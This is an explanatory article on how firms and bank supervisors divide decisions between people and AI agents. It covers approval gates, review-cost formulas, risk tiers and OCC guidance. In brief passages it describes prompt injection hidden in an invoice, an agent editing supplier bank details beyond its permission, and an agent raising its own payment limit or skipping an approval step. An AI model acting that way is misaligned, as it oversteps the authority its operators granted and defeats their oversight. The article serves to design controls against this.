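# People and software agents in business decision making and risk analysis

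## What it means to share a business decision with a software agent

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal someone else has set, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Programs that compare prices or monitor stock levels have acted on behalf of businesses for decades. Newer agents run on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can read untidy documents, plan several steps and operate other software. Firms now give them work that used to need a clerk or a manager, such as paying invoices, setting prices, granting refunds and ordering stock. Each firm has to settle which parts of a decision the agent takes over, and when a person must approve, may step in or stays out.

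### What separates an agent from other software

Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026) recount in *Defining AI Agents* that researchers have used the word in different ways since the 1970s, and that the leading developers still stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic means systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent also cite evidence of confusion among users. Shome and colleagues (2026) found that some people misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

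For a business, the most useful way to distinguish kinds of software is by authority, meaning what the firm permits the software to do without asking again. A manufacturer with a few hundred suppliers, for example, might want software to help with their invoices. A fixed rule might schedule payment for any invoice whose total is within 2 per cent of the purchase order. It moves money, but only in the way somebody specified beforehand. A predictive model might estimate a 7 per cent chance that an invoice duplicates an earlier one, but it has no authority to act on that estimate, so a person or a rule must do so. A chatbot can explain to a clerk why two totals differ and draft a complaint to the supplier, which the clerk then sends or deletes. An agent receives a goal, such as settling the month's invoices correctly and on time, and logins to the order system, the mailbox and the bank. It then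 works out which of these to use for each invoice, and in what order. Fintech News Singapore similarly distinguishes agents from traditional and generative AI by their ability to update databases, process transactions and make payments.

The same language model may run both the chatbot and the agent, so they differ less in the model than in their permissions. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice developers make, separate from the agent's capability. They also distinguish it from agency, the capacity to form an intention and act on it, which in practice depends heavily on the agent's tools. Their example of low agency and high autonomy is an agent that can only call a calculator but runs in the background unsupervised. In the manufacturer's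 accounts department, this would be a program that checks the sums on every incoming invoice overnight and can do nothing else. An agent that holds the bank login but asks before each payment has high agency and low autonomy. A firm that wants to reduce its exposure can therefore limit an agent's tools or its autonomy, and much of the argument about agents in business is over which works better.

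### One invoice in four stages

Older research on automation offers a way to divide up a decision. Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for remotely operated undersea machines, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a recent scheme for sorting agents by risk, still begins its history of the subject with that scale. Such a scale has only one dimension, and each step up gives the machine more to do and the person less. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the idea by distinguishing four stages, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out.

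Suppose the manufacturer receives an emailed invoice for 500 valves at €40 each, €20,000 in all. To gather information, the agent opens the attachment, extracts the quantities and the bank account, and fetches the purchase order, the warehouse's delivery record and the supplier's file. The next step is analysis. The firm ordered 500 valves but the warehouse counted 460, so the firm owes €18,400 and the invoice is €1,600 too high. The bank account on the invoice also differs from the one on file, which may mean that the supplier has changed banks or that a fraudster wrote the email. The decision is whether to pay in full, pay €18,400 to the account on file, or hold the money until the supplier explains. Carrying it out means sending a payment order or an email and making an entry in the ledger.

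Either a person or the agent can take each of these four stages, which makes sixteen possible divisions even if no stage is split. The firm might let the agent gather and analyse, keep the choice for a clerk, and hand the payment order back to the agent. Or it might have a person do one part of the gathering, phoning the supplier about the new account, and leave everything else to the agent. Both arrangements would fall somewhere in the middle of a single scale of autonomy, which would hide the difference between them.

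The stages also depend on one another. If the agent fails to fetch the warehouse record, the clerk sees 500 valves ordered, 500 valves billed and a proposal to pay €20,000, and nothing on the screen looks wrong. The clerk controls the choice, but the mistake happened two stages earlier. Parasuraman and colleagues warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Here, the clerk used to compare three documents and now judges a summary of them.

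Some designers argue that more automation need not reduce human control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) describes Ben Shneiderman's framework, which plots human control and computer automation on separate axes and aims for a high level of both. A modern digital camera has both, since it handles light metering and stabilisation while the photographer keeps control of the picture. It is less clear whether an invoice agent can do the same, because a photographer sees the result at once, while an accounts clerk may not learn of a wrong payment until weeks later.

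### Four arrangements

Most ways of sharing a business decision with a software agent fall into four arrangements, which differ in who chooses, who carries out the choice, and what happens if no one at the firm responds.

| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who carries it out | If no one responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent advises | A person | A person | The invoice stays unpaid |
| The agent proposes and a person approves | The agent, subject to the person's consent | The agent | The invoice stays unpaid |
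| The agent acts and a person handles exceptions | The agent, except in flagged cases | The agent | The agent pays ordinary invoices; flagged ones wait |
| The agent acts within fixed limits | The agent | The agent, as far as the limits permit | The agent pays what the limits permit; other software blocks the rest |

An agent that only advises sends the clerk a note saying that 40 valves are missing and the bank account has changed, and suggesting that the clerk hold the payment. It has no access to the bank, and the clerk can ignore the note. An agent that proposes prepares the payment of €18,400 and stops at an approval gate, a point where it must wait for a person to accept or reject the action. The clerk formally has as much say as before, but now checks a decision instead of making one. This leaves room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence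 against it.

Under supervision by exception, the agent pays invoices by default, and a person sees only those that trip a flag or limit, such as a mismatch in quantities, a new bank account or a sum above €10,000. The valve invoice would trip all three. Researchers call it deferral when the agent hands over a case because the person is likely to decide it better. Supervision by exception directs the clerk's attention to the cases where it should be most useful, but someone has to choose the flags, and the agent pays any invoice that trips none of them without a person seeing it.

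Fixed limits work differently, because other software enforces them whatever the agent concludes. The manufacturer's payment system might accept instructions from the agent only for accounts already on file, up to €5,000 per invoice and €50,000 a day. Even if the agent has misread every document, it cannot pay an €18,400 invoice or send money to a fraudster's new account, though it can still pay a €900 invoice twice. In January 2026, IMDA, Singapore's authority for information technology and media, published a framework for agents that ties the risk of an agent's actions to their scope, their reversibility and the agent's level of autonomy, all of which a firm can adjust through such limits.

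The four arrangements correspond only loosely to the five roles that Feng and colleagues assign to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent turns to the approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, so the role falls between the approval gate and supervision by exception. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the same five levels, so a risk assessment that lists a human approver does not necessarily mean that a person sees every payment. The observer has even less to do than the approver, with activity logs to read and an emergency off-switch.

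### In, on and out of the loop

Two more familiar terms describe the person's role in these arrangements. A person is in the loop if the process cannot finish without that person's action, and on the loop if the process runs by itself while the person watches and can stop or correct it. Roughly, a clerk is in the loop if an invoice waits while the clerk is at lunch, and at most on the loop if the agent pays it. Advice and approval gates put a person in the loop for every invoice. Supervision by exception does so only for flagged invoices and leaves the person on the loop for the rest. An agent that works within fixed limits may have someone on the loop or nobody.

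A person is out of the loop when the system can handle individual cases without them. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, uses "human-out-of-the-loop" for the highest of its four levels of autonomy, at which the application can complete tasks without human intervention under normal conditions. At a lower level, users keep an overview and can correct or override automatic decisions afterwards. The ability to override a decision afterwards is more useful for some actions than for others. A clerk who reads yesterday's log can correct a ledger entry but may be unable to recover a payment from a stranger's bank account.

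Tong describes another meaning of "human in the loop," used in machine learning, in which people give feedback on a model's output to improve the model. A vendor who advertises a human in the loop may therefore mean that people helped train the software, so the buyer still has to ask who checks the payments.

### Present use, and what is in dispute

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people that the consultancy McKinsey ran in May and June 2026. Among respondents from firms with revenue of $1 billion or more, 40 per cent said their firm had moved beyond experiments and pilots to scaling agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller firms, the share stayed at 22 per cent. The shares are much lower within any one business function. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, a trade-press summary of the survey,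 gives 12 per cent for IT, 10 per cent for software engineering and 3 per cent for manufacturing. The survey responses are self-reported, and McKinsey advises companies on AI. The figures also count firms that use agents, not decisions that agents take alone.

People disagree about how much agents should decide alone. Some argue that a person should approve each consequential decision, because someone with judgement and responsibility should review a proposal before it takes effect. Others would let the agent decide and have people handle the exceptions, since people's attention is limited and most invoices are routine. A third group would divide the decision between people and agents according to what each does well. A fourth would rely less on anyone's judgement of individual cases and focus on limiting what the agent can do.

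Some of this disagreement is about values. A person may want a human to answer for a refusal even where that does not reduce errors. More of it probably comes from three questions of fact. The first is whether people and AI together decide better than the better of the two alone. If they do not, adding a clerk to a good agent, or an agent to a good clerk, can make decisions worse. The second is whether reviewers catch an agent's errors. The case for approval depends heavily on this, and so does supervision by exception for the invoices that reach a person. The third is whether anyone can know an agent's error rate before giving it authority. A firm that knows the rate can weigh it against the cost of mistakes and of reviews to decide which invoices to leave unreviewed. Without that knowledge, it has more reason to limit the damage the agent can do.

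Most firms probably combine the views. The manufacturer could cap every payment, let the agent settle small invoices that match, send larger ones to a clerk, and have a person confirm changes of bank account by phone. Official guidance also tends to favour such combinations. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the digital ministry's announcement of the IMDA framework, recommends both limits on agents' powers and checkpoints that require a person's approval.

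## How firms and supervisors analyse the risk of an agent that can act

A firm that combines payment limits with human checks must still decide how tight the limits should be and which invoices a clerk should check. Risk analysis lets it compare the options in monetary terms. Banks have applied such analysis to software for decades, and in 2026 US bank supervisors began to adapt it to agents.

### Likelihood, consequence and reversibility

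Multiplying the likelihood of an error by its consequence gives the expected loss, the average cost per case over many cases. Suppose the manufacturer has an American subsidiary whose agent handles 10,000 supplier invoices a month. If 1 per cent of the agent's proposals are wrong and each error costs $2,000 on average, the expected loss is $20 per invoice, or $200,000 a month.

The consequence of an error may be much smaller than the invoice, as with the €1,600 overcharge for the missing valves. It also depends on reversibility, which is how far the firm can undo the action and at what cost. If the agent pays a $5,000 invoice twice, a regular supplier will usually return the money or credit it against the next order. With a 90 per cent chance of recovery and $100 of staff time, the mistake costs $600 on average. If the agent sends $5,000 to a fraudster, with a 10 per cent chance of recovery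 and the same staff time, the average cost is $4,600. Reversibility also declines with time, because nobody can reclaim a double payment until someone notices it.

Other consequences are hard to value in money. A supplier may stop deliveries after waiting too long for payment, and a customer may never come back after an agent wrongly refuses a refund. Firms can include a rough estimate of such harms in the risk calculation, or leave them out and forbid certain actions instead.

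Residual risk is what remains once controls are in place. If a clerk reviews every proposal and catches 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the expected loss falls from $20 to $8 per invoice, which still leaves $80,000 a month. The firm can add more controls or accept the remaining risk. In September 2026 the US banking agencies proposed new guidance on banks' dealings with outside suppliers. According to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*, it would explicitly allow banks to accept some residual risk where reducing it is impractical or where they have few alternatives. Mondaq's *US Federal Banking Agencies Propose Revised Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* reports that the agencies faulted their own 2023 text for implying "an impossible goal of risk elimination".

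### When a review is worth its cost

A review prevents some losses, but it takes time, and the reviewer sometimes stops a correct payment. Whether a review is worthwhile depends on six quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a proposal is wrong | 1% |
| L | Loss if a wrong proposal goes through | $2,000 |
| d | Detection rate: share of wrong proposals that the reviewer catches | 60% |
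| c | Cost of one review | $4 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer blocks a correct proposal | 2% |
| B | Cost of blocking a correct proposal, such as a late fee | $50 |

Without a review, the expected loss per proposal is p·L. With one, the firm always pays c. A wrong proposal still gets through with probability p·(1 − d) and costs L, and the reviewer blocks a correct proposal with probability (1 − p)·f, at a cost of B. The total is c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·B, and the review pays when this is less than p·L. Subtracting p·(1 − d)·L from both sides leaves:

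p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is the cost of the review. In the example, the review saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $2,000, or $12 per invoice. It costs $4.99, made up of $4 for the clerk's time and $0.99 for correct payments held up by mistake. On 10,000 invoices a month, the firm gains about $70,000. If the clerk catches only 20 per cent of the errors, the review saves $4 per invoice but still costs $4.99, so the firm would do better without it. To break even, the clerk must catch about 25 per cent of the errors, which is $4.99 divided by the $20 expected loss per invoice without review. A firm therefore needs to measure what share of errors its clerks catch before it relies on their review.

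The same formula gives thresholds for the other quantities. With a detection rate of 60 per cent, reviewing every invoice costs more than it saves once the agent's error rate falls below about 0.42 per cent, or one in 240. At an error rate of 1 per cent, reviewing an invoice costs more than it saves if a mistake would cost less than about $830. This is the usual reasoning behind sending only large or unusual invoices to a person.

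In this calculation, the detection rate has to be the share of the potential loss that the clerk prevents, because errors differ in size. Suppose that of the 100 wrong proposals in a month, 90 would cost $200 each and 10 would cost $18,200 each. The average is still $2,000. If the clerk catches 60 of the small errors and none of the large ones, the detection rate by number of errors is still 60 per cent, but the review prevents losses of only $12,000 instead of $120,000. Since reviewing the month's invoices costs $49,900, the firm loses about $38,000 by doing it.

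A hurried review can also pay for itself even if it catches few errors. If six minutes of a clerk's time costs $4, one minute costs about 67 cents. A clerk who spends a minute on each invoice and catches 10 per cent of the errors saves $2 for an outlay of about $1.66, but $18 of the original $20 in expected loss remains. The formula only compares a given review with no review, so the firm must decide separately whether it can accept the residual risk.

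The sum leaves out the cost of correcting the errors the clerk finds. It also treats the detection rate as fixed, although a clerk who rarely sees a mistake may stop looking for one. A firm may need a reviewer even when review doesn't save money. The EU's AI Act, for example, will require human oversight of high-risk uses.

### What the average hides

Two agents with the same error rate can expose a firm to very different losses. Suppose first that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one invoice does not make a mistake on the next more likely. With 10,000 invoices a month and an error rate of 1 per cent, the firm should expect 100 mistakes a month. The standard deviation, a measure of how far the number typically differs from its average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. In roughly 95 months out of 100, there will be between 80 and 120 mistakes. At $2,000 each, these would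 cost between $160,000 and $240,000 without a review, which the firm can budget for as a shop budgets for theft.

Now suppose the agent normally makes no mistakes, but each month there is a 1 per cent chance of a fault that spoils every invoice. For instance, the model's supplier might release an update that misreads decimal commas. The average is again 100 mistakes a month, but 99 months out of 100 have none and the other has 10,000, which puts $20 million at risk. The chance of at least one such month in a year is about 11 per cent. There is also a 79 per cent chance that the agent will have a perfect record after two years.

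Most agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and even a slight tendency for errors to occur together makes the number of mistakes much more variable. If ρ is the correlation between errors on any two invoices and n is the number of invoices, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is n·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)·ρ]. If ρ is only 0.01, the standard deviation rises from about 10 mistakes to about 100. A month with 200 mistakes, which independent errors would practically never produce, is then only one standard deviation above the average.

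Agents seem more likely than a team of clerks to repeat the same error, because one model with one set of instructions reads every invoice. A fault can also affect many firms at once. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) points out in *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* that many software vendors build on AI from other companies, so a bank may depend on a supplier with whom it has no contract.

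A reviewer can catch a fault shared by many proposals only if the fault is visible. A clerk would probably notice within the hour if every total were ten times too high, but may approve every proposal if the agent has stopped fetching the warehouse's delivery records. So an average detection rate of 60 per cent could mean that the clerk catches about six errors in ten every month, or every error in some months and none in others.

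The possible loss also depends on how quickly someone finds the fault. With 500 invoices on each of 20 working days, a fault found on the first evening can cost up to $1 million, and one found at the end of the month up to $20 million. The review formula does not account for this, because it treats a steady loss of $200,000 a month the same as a 1 per cent chance of losing $20 million. A firm with $5 million in the bank could survive months of the steady loss but not a single loss of $20 million.

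### Model risk management, from credit scores to agents

Banks faced the problem of shared errors long before they had agents. A model that underestimates the chance of default does so for thousands of loans at once. Banks control this through model risk management, which covers harm from decisions based on incorrect model outputs and harm from sound models used for the wrong purpose.

The work starts with an inventory of the bank's models that records what each is for, who is responsible for it and where it is known to fail. The next step is validation, in which people who did not build a credit model examine its theory and data, then test its estimates on loans that its builders did not use. Independent challenge means that a competent person with no stake in the model's success questions its assumptions and has enough influence to get it changed. They might object that the data come entirely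 from years without a recession. Once the model is in use, the bank monitors it by comparing its estimates with what happens. If it predicted that 3 per cent of borrowers would default and 5 per cent did, the bank has to find out why and may have to withdraw it.

In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this approach in joint guidance usually called SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and also supervises banks, adopted the guidance in 2017. For fifteen years it was the standard reference for American banks.

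The method is harder to apply to an agent that runs on a language model. The agent may treat the same invoice differently on two occasions, and its supplier can change the model without the bank's involvement. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking*, the law firm Steptoe (2026) explains that validating it once may therefore not be enough. An agent also takes actions as well as producing estimates, so a validator has to assess what it can do as well as how accurate it is.

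The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The OCC issued the new guidance as Bulletin 2026-13. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* identifies the Federal Reserve's version as SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance as most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies will not criticise a bank for departing from it. It excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider both novel and rapidly changing.

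Their definition of a model also excludes deterministic rules, meaning software that always does the same thing with the same input and has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Read literally, the guidance therefore does not cover an invoice agent that runs on a language model or a simple program that pays any invoice that matches a purchase order. It does cover a statistical model that estimates the chance of a duplicate invoice but cannot pay anything.

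The agencies said in April that they planned to issue a request for information on model risk "in the near future", with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. That request does not seem to have appeared by late November 2026. The FDIC did publish a request that mentions agentic AI, but it is about how the agency examines banks' information technology, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

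Supervisors were questioning banks about AI before they had new federal guidance for agents. In September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, an association of state agencies, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners. Those agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). In October Reuters reported that the three federal agencies were all asking about banks' AI controls, according to *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

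### The OCC's framework of November 2026

The OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54 on 4 November 2026. *Super Intelligence* (OCC, 2026) presents the bulletin as support for examiners who evaluate banks' use of super intelligence in ordinary business. "Super intelligence" is the current federal term for what American law had called artificial intelligence, and it does not imply that a system surpasses people. The OCC (2026) groups the framework's sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. Several components are familiar from model risk management, but the OCC gives much more space to what a system may do and how a bank can stop it.

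An agent's purpose covers the actions that the bank permits it to take. In *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”*, the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the OCC suggests banks state these boundaries in terms they can test. For example, "The agent pays only accounts already on file" is much easier to test than "The agent handles supplier payments". An examiner may treat an action outside the approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. An invoice agent that edits a supplier's bank details without permission has overreached its authority, even if it then pays the right company. A check for wrong payments alone would miss this.

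The risk pillar covers the harm that would result if the agent's output or action were unfit for its purpose. A bank may assess this harm before it deploys the agent and again after any material change. The control pillar covers ways to prevent that harm, including human review, data governance and cybersecurity. The OCC regards an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker could exploit. For example, a fraudster might hide instructions to the agent in the text of an invoice (prompt injection), and the damage would depend on what the agent's logins allow.

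Human review is part of both control and oversight, whether the human is in or on the loop. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* stresses that the reviewer needs enough expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or halt an action. Greenberg Traurig adds that a high volume of approvals can leave too little time for proper review. Rushing lowers both the cost of a review and the detection rate in the review formula, so a bank that tracks only the cost will mistake rushed reviews for an improvement.

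Oversight also includes deciding who monitors the agent and who answers for it. In *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. A monthly average may show nothing unusual until a shared fault occurs.

Resilience is the bank's ability to detect and contain a failure, recover from it and repair the damage while its essential business continues. Ordinary contingency plans deal with systems that stop working, but an agent can take harmful actions while running normally in a technical sense. The OCC's suggestions therefore include automatic cut-offs and limits on how fast an agent may act. According to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026), repair might involve identifying every affected customer, assessing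 the harm to each, and having someone independent confirm that the work is complete. If a customer-service agent had quoted the wrong fee for a month, these steps could take far longer than correcting the agent.

Assurance means evidence that the other controls still work. It comes from testing, records, audits, independent challenge and checks on suppliers. If an administrator lifted a payment cap for one urgent invoice and forgot to restore it, the documentation would still show the cap as in place. A test payment above the cap would reveal the problem.

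### Four tiers, and what determines them

The OCC also offers an illustrative scheme that sorts uses of AI into four risk tiers, so that uses with similar consequences can receive similarly strong controls. The table summarises the profiles and examples that Crowell & Moring gives.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Critical | Acts directly and at least partly autonomously; hard or impossible to reverse; high financial or customer impact | Autonomous payment agent, real-time credit decisions, release of fraud holds, market access |
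| 2: High | Acts directly or carries great weight in a decision; a person on the loop; moderate to high impact | AI-assisted underwriting, messages an agent sends to customers, handling of money-laundering alerts, help with changes to internal code or data access |
| 3: Moderate | Supports a decision; a person must be in the loop; reversible; limited sensitive data | Document summaries for credit memos, research with an agent's help |
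| 4: Low | Takes no direct action and exposes no customer or financial data; people keep full control | Internal productivity tools, general help with code, answers to employees' questions |

Help with code appears in both Tier 2 and Tier 4, so you can't tell a product's tier from its name alone. An assistant can do little harm by suggesting a spreadsheet formula, but if the same assistant can also change who sees customers' accounts, it belongs near the top tier.

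Morrison Foerster lists the factors a bank might score: the consequence of the decision, reversibility, customer and financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability, provenance, the scope of permissions, and interdependencies with other systems. Provenance means where the system comes from, such as whether the bank built or bought it. Explainability matters legally in lending because a bank that refuses credit must be able to give the applicant its reasons.

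On this list, impact and reversibility correspond to L in the review formula, while provenance and interdependencies relate to the danger of a shared fault. The list is only illustrative, but nothing on it corresponds directly to p, the agent's error rate. One reason to leave the error rate out is that a bank can often judge how much damage an agent could do before it can reliably measure how often the agent will err. The drawback is that an excellent payment agent and a poor one with the same permissions would start in the same tier.

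The OCC illustrates its approach by comparing a simple rules-based agent that has authority to start transactions with a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The simple agent could present the greater risk. To use invented numbers, suppose the simple agent makes a mistake in one transaction in a thousand, each mistake costs $2,000, and nobody checks its work. Its expected loss is $2 per transaction. If the drafting tool produces one bad draft in ten and an employee spends $5 worth of time fixing each one, its expected loss is 50 cents per draft, even though it errs a hundred times as often.

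A tool that only drafts summaries could cost a bank far more than an agent that makes payments if a loan officer relies on a faulty summary to approve a large loan. The OCC therefore suggests that a use approved for internal research may need another review before it influences decisions or reaches customers.

An invoice agent can be hard to place in a tier. One that pays suppliers on its own resembles the autonomous payment agent in Tier 1. If it has to wait for a clerk's approval, a person is in the loop, as in Tier 3, but the completed transfer may be as hard to reverse as any action in Tier 1. The OCC has no mandatory scoring formula or fixed set of controls for each tier, as Greenberg Traurig notes, so the bank has to use its judgement.

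Using human oversight to set the tier is also circular. A reviewer makes a use look less risky, which can justify weaker controls elsewhere. If the reviewer merely clicks "approve", the bank has relaxed those controls because of a safeguard that does not exist. Crowell & Moring therefore advises banks to keep records of approvals and interventions. In the invoice example, a clerk with a detection rate of 60 per cent would block about 258 proposals a month, 60 wrong and 198 correct. A monthly log with only ten rejections would be a reason to investigate, although it could also mean that the agent had improved.

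### What banks must do, and a British comparison

Bulletin 2026-54 is a resource for the OCC's examiners, and the OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess their own AI or risk management, as Steptoe explains. It sets no supervisory expectations, enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements, and mostly suggests things a bank "may" or "could" do. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not define a separate risk appetite for AI. The bulletin applies to examinations of national banks, federal savings associations, and federal branches and agencies of foreign banks. The law firm Jones Day, in *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026), expects that examiners may refer to it when they evaluate a bank's AI.

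Existing law still applies to a bank whatever software it uses. If an agent misleads a customer about a fee, the bank may breach consumer protection law, whichever tier the agent was in. Examiners can also issue a "matter requiring attention", a formal demand that a bank correct a deficiency. Under OCC and FDIC rules in force since 2 November 2026, they can do so only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets a test of material financial risk. Crowell & Moring concludes that a departure from the AI framework is not enough by itself to justify such a demand. A payment agent with no working limit might still meet the financial-risk test before it had lost any money.

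The United Kingdom has firmer guidance on models but less on agents. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published five principles of model risk management in 2023. Since May 2024 it has expected banks to follow them if they have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A named senior manager must take responsibility for model risk management. The authority also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based systems that materially affect decisions but do not count as models. The American guidance of April 2026 leaves such systems out. The British principles contain no tiers for agents, so each bank has to work out how they apply to software that can make a payment.

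## The case for having a person approve each consequential decision

American and British bank supervisors largely leave banks to decide which of an agent's actions need a person's consent. People who favour approval want a firmer rule, under which someone should agree to any action that could do serious harm before it happens. They are content for an agent to read an invoice, work out what the firm owes and prepare the payment, as long as a person with the power to refuse looks at the proposal before any money moves.

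### Responsibility, missing facts and irreversible acts

A manager can ask a clerk to explain a payment, and can retrain or dismiss the clerk if the explanation is poor. A court can question the clerk under oath. A software agent can also produce an explanation, but it has no job or reputation to lose. According to a widely copied slide, IBM taught its trainees in 1979 that a computer "must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold it accountable.

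Someone still has to answer for what software does, and in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) it was the airline. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which allowed no such claims after travel. When Air Canada refused the refund, Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. The tribunal found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. It considered Air Canada to be arguing, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

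The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. The case also doesn't make human approval a legal duty. If a firm is liable for its software's mistakes whether or not anyone approved them, the customer can already sue the firm. Having a person approve each decision gives the firm a chance to prevent mistakes and someone who can explain the decision afterwards. The case also suggests that it can be hard to tell which step is consequential. Air Canada's staff did consider the refund, but by then Moffatt had bought his tickets, relying on the chatbot's answer.

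People may also know things that no database holds. The clerk at the manufacturer might have heard that the valve supplier is close to bankruptcy, so an advance payment could be lost. Or the purchasing manager may have agreed on the phone to accept a late delivery at a lower price. An agent would miss both facts even if it read every document perfectly. But this argument depends on who approves the decisions. If the firm moves approvals to a distant service centre, a person still approves each decision but lacks much of the local knowledge.

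Approval is most valuable for actions the firm can't undo. Checking a payment before it goes out, rather than after, therefore helps far more with a transfer to a fraudster than with a double payment that a regular supplier will return.

The case for requiring approval first holds only if the decision can safely wait. An invoice can usually wait a day, but a bank that suspects a thief is emptying a customer's account can't wait until a clerk is available. In that case it may be better for the software to freeze the account at once and for a person to review the freeze afterward.

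### Two people for one payment

Many firms required two people to make a large payment long before they used software agents. One employee enters the payment, and another checks the documents and releases it. Accountants call this dual control or the four-eyes principle. It catches honest mistakes and makes theft harder, because a dishonest employee needs an accomplice. Supporters of human approval see it as the same practice, with an agent in the first employee's place.

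The comparison works better for mistakes than for theft. Suppose the manufacturer used to have one clerk who entered payments and another who released them, and an agent has replaced the first. If the remaining clerk can also give the agent instructions, the clerk can have it prepare a payment to a relative's company and then approve it. The process still has two steps, but one dishonest person can now complete both. To keep its old protection, the firm would have to stop approvers from instructing the agent, or require a second person to approve large sums.

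### How an approval gate works

The firm first decides which actions the gate should stop. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, classify each action by its impact, meaning how much damage it would do if it were wrong, and by whether anyone could undo it. Software then applies three rules in order. It blocks forbidden actions unconditionally, lets low-risk ones through, and sends whatever is left to a person. The order matters because an action that matches both a "deny" rule and an "allow" rule stays blocked, and one that nobody foresaw goes to a person by default. The manufacturer might sort its agent's actions like this:

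| Proposed action | Damage if wrong | Can the firm undo it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the warehouse's delivery record | Very little | Nothing to undo | Goes ahead |
| Pay €180 to a regular supplier's account on file | Small | Usually | Goes ahead |
| Pay €18,400 to the account on file | Large | Usually, after a delay | Waits for a person |
| Replace a supplier's bank details | Large | Not once money has gone out | Waits for a person |
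| Raise the agent's own payment limit | Very large | Perhaps not | Blocked |

If the agent proposes to pay €18,400 for the 460 valves that arrived, something other than the agent has to hold the payment, because an agent that is only instructed to ask first may not do so. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) puts a separate layer of software between the agent and its tools. The layer intercepts the action, pauses the work and shows a person the proposal with its context. This works only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank.

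The clerk then needs evidence as well as a proposal. For the valves, this means the invoice, the purchase order, the warehouse's count, both bank accounts and the agent's reason for choosing one account. The gate is safer if it fetches the documents from the original systems instead of relying on the agent's summary, because the clerk would still see a delivery record that the agent overlooked.

The clerk approves the payment, rejects it or corrects it. The gate records who decided, when, what the screen showed and, ideally, the clerk's reason. An approval should cover only that amount and account, so that the agent has to ask again if it changes either. After an approval, the agent sends the payment and updates the ledger. After a rejection, it receives the clerk's reason and takes the next step, such as writing to the supplier. The firm also has to decide what happens if nobody responds.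 For a payment, the obvious choice is to keep waiting and alert a second person before the due date.

Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype and ran it 50 times on each of three test applications, with deliberate faults in half the runs. A script acted as the reviewer and approved everything. The runs show that software can pause an agent, collect a decision and keep a record, but not whether a person would have made good decisions.

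The sorting rules can also fail. Huang and Zhou point out that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain. They add that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together. If the manufacturer's gate stops only payments above €5,000, four payments of €4,600 would go through without approval, although they total €18,400, so the rule should also cover the total paid to each supplier.

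### Why approval can't cover every action

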